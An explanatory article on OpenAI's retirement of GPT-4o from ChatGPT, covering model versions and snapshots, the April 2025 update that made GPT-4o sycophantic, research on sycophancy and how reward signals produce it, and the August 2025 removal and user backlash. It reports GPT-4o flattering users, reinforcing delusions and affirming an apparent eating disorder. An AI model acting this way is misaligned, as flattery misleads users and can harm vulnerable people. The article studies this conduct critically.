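# OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

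## GPT-4o and what it means to retire a model

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the removal on 29 January, along with that of several other models, and left developers' access to GPT-4o unchanged. OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched the successor GPT-5, but restored it within days after users protested.

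### The model

The "o" stands for "omni", meaning that the model handles text, images and sound. Before GPT-4o, spoken conversations with ChatGPT used three models in sequence: one transcribed the speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third converted the reply to speech. According to OpenAI's launch post of 13 May, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), users waited 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 with GPT-4. The second model received only the transcript, so it lost tone of voice and background noise, and the reply could not include a laugh. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as one neural network across text, vision and audio, and the average delay fell to 320 milliseconds, about the length of the pause between two people talking.

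When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the model accepted text and images but produced only text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new voice feature arrived that September, for some paying subscribers. The launch did immediately give more people access to a model of this class. GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, on English text and code, but it ran twice as fast at half the price for developers, and OpenAI included it in the free tier of ChatGPT.

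GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and was in the app for 641 days in total, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The total includes the days in August 2025 when the model was unavailable. By Wu's count, no other default has lasted as long, excluding the model ChatGPT launched with.

### Weights, snapshots and the version in ChatGPT

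A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. The weights and the input text together determine how likely each possible next word is. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

Training has two broad stages: pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant with a recognisable manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal answers. Then it has the model write replies to prompts, rates them by several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated replies more likely. Changing the signals, or how much each one counts, can give the same base model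 a different personality.

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training and all under the same name. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI told users that they would tend to prefer the new version, but admitted that it could not tell them exactly how the replies differed. In November, it said the model's writing had become more natural. In January 2025, it extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and made the model "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis. In March, it cut back the emojis and made replies slightly shorter. In April, it released an update that made the model flattering, then withdrew it within days. Someone who used "GPT-4o" daily through that year used several sets of weights in turn.

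OpenAI can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT puts before the user's messages. In April 2025 it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began restoring the weights of the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Developers, who reach OpenAI's models through a paid interface called the API, can avoid the drift by requesting a snapshot, a dated version whose weights do not change. The API's model page, OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, lists gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The bare name gpt-4o is an alias for the August snapshot. According to OpenAI's model listing, another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. So in spring 2025, a developer who requested gpt-4o got a model from the previous August, while ChatGPT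 users got one from that same week. A participant in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explained this difference.

Changes to the moving version were hard to follow even for people who paid attention. When OpenAI updated it in March 2025, the software developer Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes consisted of a single tweet. OpenAI said that month it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks. Wu reports that it had not done so as of August 2026, and that the November 2024 snapshot was still the newest dated version. The GPT-4o of 2025, which most of the later dispute concerns, therefore never had a dated name that anyone could use to request it again.

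### ChatGPT and the API

OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's default model, and paying subscribers can choose a different one from a menu called the model picker. While GPT-4o was the default, free users got it until they reached a usage limit, then switched to a smaller model. Once GPT-5 became the default, only paying users could choose GPT-4o.

Through the API, a developer's software specifies a model in each request, and the developer pays by the amount of text. For gpt-4o, the price was $2.50 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $10 per million received. Individuals can use the API too, but they need a program to access it and have to supply the instructions and conversation history that ChatGPT otherwise handles.

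ChatGPT and the API have separate lists of models, so OpenAI can remove a model from one and keep it on the other, as it did with GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page, explains that GPT-4o remains in the API and that old ChatGPT conversations continue with newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users configure within ChatGPT. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they run on separate models with a similar base. However, on 17 February, within four days of retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API. This was the version closest to what ChatGPT users knew, and OpenAI had told developers the previous November that it would shut it down.

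OpenAI uses its terms for retiring models inconsistently. Its API documentation calls a model "active" when no retirement is planned, "deprecated" when a retirement has been announced but the model still works, and "shutdown" when it stops accepting requests. But the ChatGPT help page applies "deprecated" to models that had already been removed. "Legacy" also has two meanings. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier version of the API page, it means a model that no longer receives updates, whereas in ChatGPT it means an older model that subscribers can still select. "Retirement" more plainly means the end of access in a given product.

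None of these terms specifies what happens to a model's weights, which a company can keep after it stops serving the model. Anthropic, the competitor that makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, though it will continue to retire models.

### Why companies retire models

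Much of the reason is hardware. To answer promptly, a model needs its weights loaded in the memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that run it. A GPU can process many requests in one batch, but only if they are for the same model, so a little-used model occupies chips that it cannot keep busy. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, measured this at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider that hosts a large marketplace of models. Of 779 models, the least-used 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Those GPUs each handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second on average, while a busy one can handle several. Anthropic says that cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

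Engineers can reduce this cost. One method is to load a model only when someone asks for it, but then the user has to wait while the system reloads the weights and prepares the chips, as *C2CServe* (2026) describes. Xiang and colleagues had many models share GPUs by switching between models very quickly, which cut the number of GPUs needed for tens of models from 1,192 to 213. Sharing is harder with the biggest models because, as *ModelLess* (2026) points out, a large model spread across several GPUs leaves no room on them for a second.

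OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or what it costs to run, so outsiders cannot calculate how far this applies to it. The waste at Alibaba came from models with too few requests to keep a chip busy. If a model has enough regular users to keep its chips busy, the argument from idle hardware is much weaker, though the same chips could still be used for something else.

Staff time is also scarce, and OpenAI gave this as its reason in January 2026, saying that retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use. Safety work takes some of that time. When a company improves how its newest model handles a danger, it must retrain the older ones, work around them, or accept that they lag behind. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick-answering version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. ChatGPT would send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant even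 if the user had selected another quick-answering model.

Another reason to retire a model is to shorten the list that users choose from. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a way to simplify ChatGPT into a single system that switches between models automatically, and when it announced a batch of API shutdowns in April 2026, it said it wanted to make choosing a model easier for developers. This looks like the weakest of the reasons, at least for ChatGPT, since a company can keep an old model where only people looking for it will find it. By May 2026, OpenAI was doing this with two other models, o3 and GPT-4.5, which paying users could reach only through a settings page.

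Cost limits how many old models a company can keep available, but the company can still choose which ones. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and on request in its API, because many users and researchers found it particularly compelling. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, and cites the same cost, which rises roughly linearly with the number of models kept available.

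### Why a better-scoring successor can behave differently

Companies mostly compare models by benchmarks, standard sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Little can be learned from the scores about how long a model's replies are, how readily it refuses requests, or how it responds to someone who has had a bad day. Post-training shapes all of these traits, and two models can solve the same equation equally well yet differ in every one. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in March 2026, when it updated the tone and conversational flow of a later model and described these as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

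The April 2025 update is better evidence than any such remark. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Only some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and then had to withdraw it. Since the company's tests could miss a change that large between two versions of one model, good scores cannot establish that a different model will converse like the old one.

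OpenAI advises developers who are switching models to run representative requests on both and compare the outputs. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, another thread on the developer forum, a developer of creative and companion-like applications who had made such a comparison reported that newer models refused more often and used a less varied vocabulary than chatgpt-4o-latest. This is a single account of in-house tests by someone who wanted the old model kept, but it fits Anthropic's acknowledgment that some users of its own models find a specific one especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable.

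Preferring the older model does not make it better for the user. People may like a model because it is warm or because it agrees with them too easily, and users can find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the release of an update that makes GPT-4o flatter its users |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI restores the previous version |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default; OpenAI removes GPT-4o from the app |
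| August 2025, within days | OpenAI brings GPT-4o back for paying users |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will route some sensitive conversations to other models |
| 27 September 2025 | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirms that the system may switch models in mid-conversation |
| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI tells developers that chatgpt-4o-latest will end |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
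| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI shuts down chatgpt-4o-latest in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Access through business, enterprise and education customers' custom GPTs ends |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of the last two GPT-4o snapshots |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date of the first snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date of the last two snapshots |

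## The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT now flattered them absurdly. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

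Some of the replies were silly, and others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT told someone who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

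The change to the system prompt quickly reduced the flattery, but the flattering version was in general use for about four days before OpenAI fully replaced it.

### How ratings can produce flattery

A company can train a chatbot to flatter without intending to, because part of the training depends on what people like. Usually, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). If people choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, its score ends up about 0.41 higher. Engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The score doesn't record why people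 chose an answer, so if they often chose one because it agreed with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It did not say how much weight this signal had, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job to sell soap. One answer explains the risks, and the other calls the plan brave. An existing signal scores answers for accuracy and usefulness, and the new one scores how likely the user is to click thumbs-up.

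| Invented example | Existing signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total before | Total after (60% existing, 40% thumbs-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The candid answer wins before the change and the flattering one wins after it, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how far such scores shift a model's behaviour. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores. In the invented example, suppose the model initially gives the flattering answer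 20% of the time and β is 10. Training with the old totals cuts that share to 3%. Training with the new totals raises it to 27%, or to 65% if β is 50.

Reward models do not always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had pushed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores favoured it and less common on the rest. The same procedure can therefore make a model more honest, depending on what people reward. The experiment covered factual mistakes and did not use OpenAI's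 own reward signals, so it supports the mechanism but cannot show how much of the April flattery came from it.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to reward replies that repeat it. This bears directly on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, which people use to rate replies to their own messages.

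### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI first explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

OpenAI's second post, on 2 May, gave a much more detailed explanation. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler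 explanation from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI called its own an early assessment, and neither of its posts describes retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away.

Engineers built many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these on a small number of users. The update was the version that did best, which staff came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often people returned had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

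Before a release, experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described milder and less specific concerns. It said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

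OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. So the only evidence against the update was the impressions of a few staff. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch on testers' judgement even when user trials looked good. This change best addresses what went wrong in April, when the test results looked good. The company also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its first post had proposed giving more weight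 to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but the model would still be learning from what users like.

### The GPT-4o that stayed in service

ChatGPT still flattered users after OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. It adjusted GG's system prompt, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the successor model, acknowledged that system prompts have less effect on replies than post-training does.

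Signs of trouble had also appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary from that spring, likewise describes the April update as worsening ChatGPT's existing pattern of reinforcing delusions. HH is therefore not representative of GPT-4o as a whole. The model that users later fought to keep, and that lawsuits blamed for harming individuals, was mostly the one in service before and after those four days.

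### How GPT-4o compares with later models

OpenAI had withdrawn HH before these measurements were made, so they apply to other versions of GPT-4o. The company's own figures date from August 2025. It gave the models a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT conversations and scored the replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the quick-answering version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI had used a similar sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a good result on this test was partly to be expected. Early trials with real users are more persuasive. Sycophantic replies in those trials were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users, though OpenAI called this measurement preliminary.

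*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, also found GPT-4o more sycophantic than GPT-5. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a trusting user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudo-scientific ideas. Two research assistants scored every instance of praise or sycophancy for strength, from 1 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 points per turn in the ChatGPT app and 1.98 through the API, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for GPT-5. The gap was wider for replies that reinforced delusions, where GPT-4o averaged 3.57 in the app and GPT-5 averaged 1.06.

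The sycophancy scores are rough because the two assistants often disagreed about them (the correlation between their ratings was only 0.21). The results also date quickly. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in API tests in August, but by October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. Still, the main differences between the models held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used, including an automated one.

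In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer chatbots, including a later ChatGPT, and found them generally more sycophantic in their apps than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, but Klem and Peters measured subtler behaviour, such as softening deserved criticism or taking the user's side in a quarrel. They also point out that two established tests rank the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. A claim that GPT-4o is more sycophantic than another model therefore needs to specify the kind of sycophancy and whether researchers measured it in the app or through the API.

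The evidence for a general improvement since GPT-4o is weaker than the GPT-5 figures alone suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) presented AI models with 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, in which the user already leaned one way. They counted the arguments each model gave for and against that leaning. Besides GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, they tested 102 models from 17 companies. Every one gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, and there was no significant trend after 2024. However, the study tested for one-sided advice, so a model could stop praising its users excessively without doing any better on the test.

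### Warmth and flattery

Many users liked GPT-4o because it was warm, and some found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had been working on that warmth long before April 2025, so it did not begin with the new thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Model Behavior team had helped change ChatGPT's voice over several years from that of a "prudent robot" to that of an empathetic friend. The same team objected to HH, so it could evidently tell warmth from flattery.

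But training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic even without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it also widened when the user expressed sadness. They then trained three of the models, again including GPT-4o, on cold rewrites of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone did not cause the warm models' additional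 errors.

Part of this link may come from how Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth. Their warm replies included validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the view that GPT-4o's warmth and some of its everyday flattery came from the same training. But OpenAI traced the excess flattery in April to particular changes and could undo it while keeping the model warm.

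People don't always want more flattery, either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 participants discussed decisions with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 without knowing which. Participants found a version that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable on five-point scales. But the participants had only short exchanges about set tasks, and someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year might well have chosen differently.

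## The removal of August 2025 and its reversal

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT accounts the same day, without warning. By about noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman had promised to return it to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan, and on Tuesday 12 August it was back in the main menu for all paying users. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the episode the largest user backlash in the company's history.

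### What GPT-5 was in ChatGPT

The name GPT-5 covered several models, mainly a fast one and GPT-5 Thinking, a slower reasoning model for harder questions. A component called the router chose between them for each message. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continually trained the router on data from real use, including when people switched models manually and which replies they preferred. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over.

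OpenAI wanted the router because the old menu had grown into a list of names such as 4o, o3 and o4-mini. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing. Many people never used the menu, so they stayed on GPT-4o and missed the reasoning models. The router would give them a reasoning model whenever a question needed one.

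GPT-5's fast model replaced GPT-4o, and its reasoning model replaced o3, according to the OpenAI system card pairings listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 less effusive than GPT-4o, with fewer emojis. It acknowledged in its launch post that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said that other gains would keep conversations good. Users who wanted a different manner could choose from four preset personalities, named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

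### Launch day

About 13 minutes into the launch livestream, a presenter said that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models" and proposed to give them a proper goodbye. The presenter asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 each for a heartfelt but hopeful eulogy to the older models. The comparison appears in The Sun's transcript of the broadcast, *OpenAI launches HIGHLY anticipated GPT-5 model as AI race ramps up* (2025). GPT-4o's text, loaded in advance, included "a heartfelt farewell to the models that came before", and the presenter found one of its lines generic and "templated". GPT-5's began "Friends, colleagues, curious strangers who became regulars". The presenter preferred its rhythm and said that GPT-5 made things more genuine and emotionally resonant.

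OpenAI had thus asked GPT-4o to write what was in effect its own obituary, then criticized the result for lacking feeling, the quality that the model's admirers would soon defend. The demonstration's planners presumably expected little grief, and Altman confirmed this a week later when he told reporters that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with the upgrade.

The day's release notes listed eight models for retirement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Ordinary accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened in the nearest equivalent model, so a chat begun with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5.

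BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that subscribers to Pro, Team and Enterprise plans had the older models from the start. Enterprise and education customers were to keep them for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, and developers' API access did not change. The removal therefore affected free users and Plus subscribers.

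The router then broke, and Altman said the next day that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He did not explain where messages went in the meantime. Presumably many hard questions went to the fast model, which would explain the poor answers. OpenAI also changed the router's "decision boundary", the point at which it switches from one model to the other, so that people would get the right model more often. This implies that the router had been making some bad choices even when it worked.

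ChatGPT did not clearly show which model had answered. A user who received a short, flat, mistaken reply that Thursday could not know whether GPT-5 was a worse model, whether the router had failed, or whether this was simply GPT-5's normal tone. Complaints about quality and tone therefore arrived together, although they probably had different causes. The router fault can explain bad reasoning on launch day, but it does not explain the coldness well, because a working router would probably have treated a message about a lonely evening as easy and sent it to the fast model anyway. OpenAI was still working on a warmer GPT-5 five days later.

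### The question session on Reddit

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues took questions on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum for the product's users. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* describes how GPT-4o's removal became the biggest recurring theme. One person wrote, "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend." Altman called this an "evocative image" and said OpenAI was working on something. He also said the company was looking into a request for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

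At about noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman firmly promised in a Reddit reply that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Willison copied the reply six minutes after it was posted that day, although Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to Sunday. In an X post the same Friday, also preserved by Willison (2025), Altman said that OpenAI would double Plus subscribers' GPT-5 limits, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to select the reasoning model manually.

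### What users objected to

The removal disrupted how some people worked. One subscriber, who cancelled over the change, had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and asked what kind of company "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) takes this complaint from a report in The Verge and treats it as the reasonable one. It argues that paying customers can expect notice, but that nobody can expect an old model to stay available for ever.

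Others missed GPT-4o's tone. Fortune (2025) reports that people compared GPT-5 to an "overworked secretary". Willison quotes a commenter who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and found that GPT-5 felt different enough to impair that work.

Some users felt the loss personally. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people in relationships with chatbots, one member was afraid to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating. In an r/ChatGPT post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The user who wrote of losing "my only friend" was referring to GPT-4.5, not GPT-4o. Journalists picked out these posts that week, so they show that such reactions existed but not how common they were. Researchers later studied such posts systematically.

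The router annoyed people who had liked choosing a model themselves. Some suspected that OpenAI was using it to send them to cheaper models. Platformer shared the suspicion, arguing that companies will push customers towards the cheapest option when they can. No evidence emerged that week that OpenAI had done so. According to Goldman, Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routers, believed but could not confirm that the system sometimes split one request between models and joined their answers, leaving small contradictions.

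People in the session also complained about usage limits and asked for the return of unlimited use. Altman agreed that heavy users should have an unlimited option. One person found the $20 plan too small and the $200 plan excessive. OpenAI could fix these problems with more computing capacity and did so quickly, setting the limit for GPT-5 Thinking at 3,000 messages a week by 12 August.

### OpenAI's explanation

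Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that the removal was meant to make ChatGPT simpler, because average users found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question. He said that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". OpenAI had kept the old models on the $200 Pro plan because it expected demanding users to be there. By Turley's account, it overlooked how many of them were on cheaper plans.

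But OpenAI could have simplified the menu without removing the old models, and within days it was offering GPT-4o to users who turned on a setting. Turley himself said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, at least for a time, was "a miss".

Altman admitted on X that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). He said the longer-term answer was to let each user adjust the model's tone.

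In a post on 10 August, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to have suddenly removed models that users "depended on in their workflows". He apologised to people who had lost a tool, but discussed those who had lost a companion mainly as a cause for concern.

He wrote that people had used technology, including AI, in self-destructive ways, and that many treated ChatGPT as "a sort of therapist or life coach", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Turley told Heath more bluntly that people calling the chatbot their only and best friend was a side effect, not something he had wanted to build.

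OpenAI was therefore restoring GPT-4o while worrying about some of the people who most wanted it. Shortly before the launch, it had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison shared, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for life advice, but that an abrupt change could itself be a painful loss for those who already do.

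At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with a model, but he gave no number. When asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o, he answered "not an ounce".

The commitment that mattered most later was to give notice before any retirement. On 12 August, Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice". Turley promised a "heads-up" on when and how it would happen, as OpenAI already gave developers and enterprise customers. He also said he would love to keep GPT-4o unless there was a major reason to remove it. Neither said how much notice users would get. Platformer said people deserved several months.

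Even generous notice would not have prevented all the distress. On 2 August, about 200 people had gathered in San Francisco for a mock funeral for Claude 3, an Anthropic model family. Anthropic had given two months' notice before shutting off access to the models concerned.

### What came back, and for whom

GPT-4o first reappeared for Plus subscribers over the weekend, behind a setting called "show legacy models". Dana wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that many Plus users never saw the option and that those who did lost it again on 9 August. Dana also said that OpenAI's customer support had promised in writing in June that the company would not remove any existing models when it launched GPT-5. Both claims rely on this one user's account.

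On 12 August, OpenAI moved GPT-4o into the main menu for all paying users, next to new "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" options for GPT-5, VentureBeat reported.

| Plan and monthly price | GPT-4o on 7 August | Weekend of 9–10 August | From 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Removed as GPT-5 arrived | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Plus, $20 | Removed as GPT-5 arrived | Behind a setting | In the main menu |
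| Pro, $200, and Team, $30 | Kept as a legacy model | Kept | In the main menu |
| Enterprise and education | Kept | Kept | In the main menu |

Free users never got GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the new price left many vulnerable people "in the lurch". The number of people affected is unclear. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) put paying subscribers at 5 million of about 700 million weekly users, but it appears to misread OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), which counts 5 million paid users for its business products alone.

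A second setting restored GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to Plus subscribers, but OpenAI reserved GPT-4.5 for the Pro plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs". Plus subscribers who had used GPT-4.5 had to upgrade from a $20 subscription to a $200 one to use it again.

GPT-5 also remained the default. Before 7 August, people got GPT-4o without selecting it. Afterwards they had to pay for access and select it, so its share of use was bound to fall whatever people thought of it.

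### Why the protest worked

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. In January 2026, it said it had done so because of feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's style. Several people in the Reddit session said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

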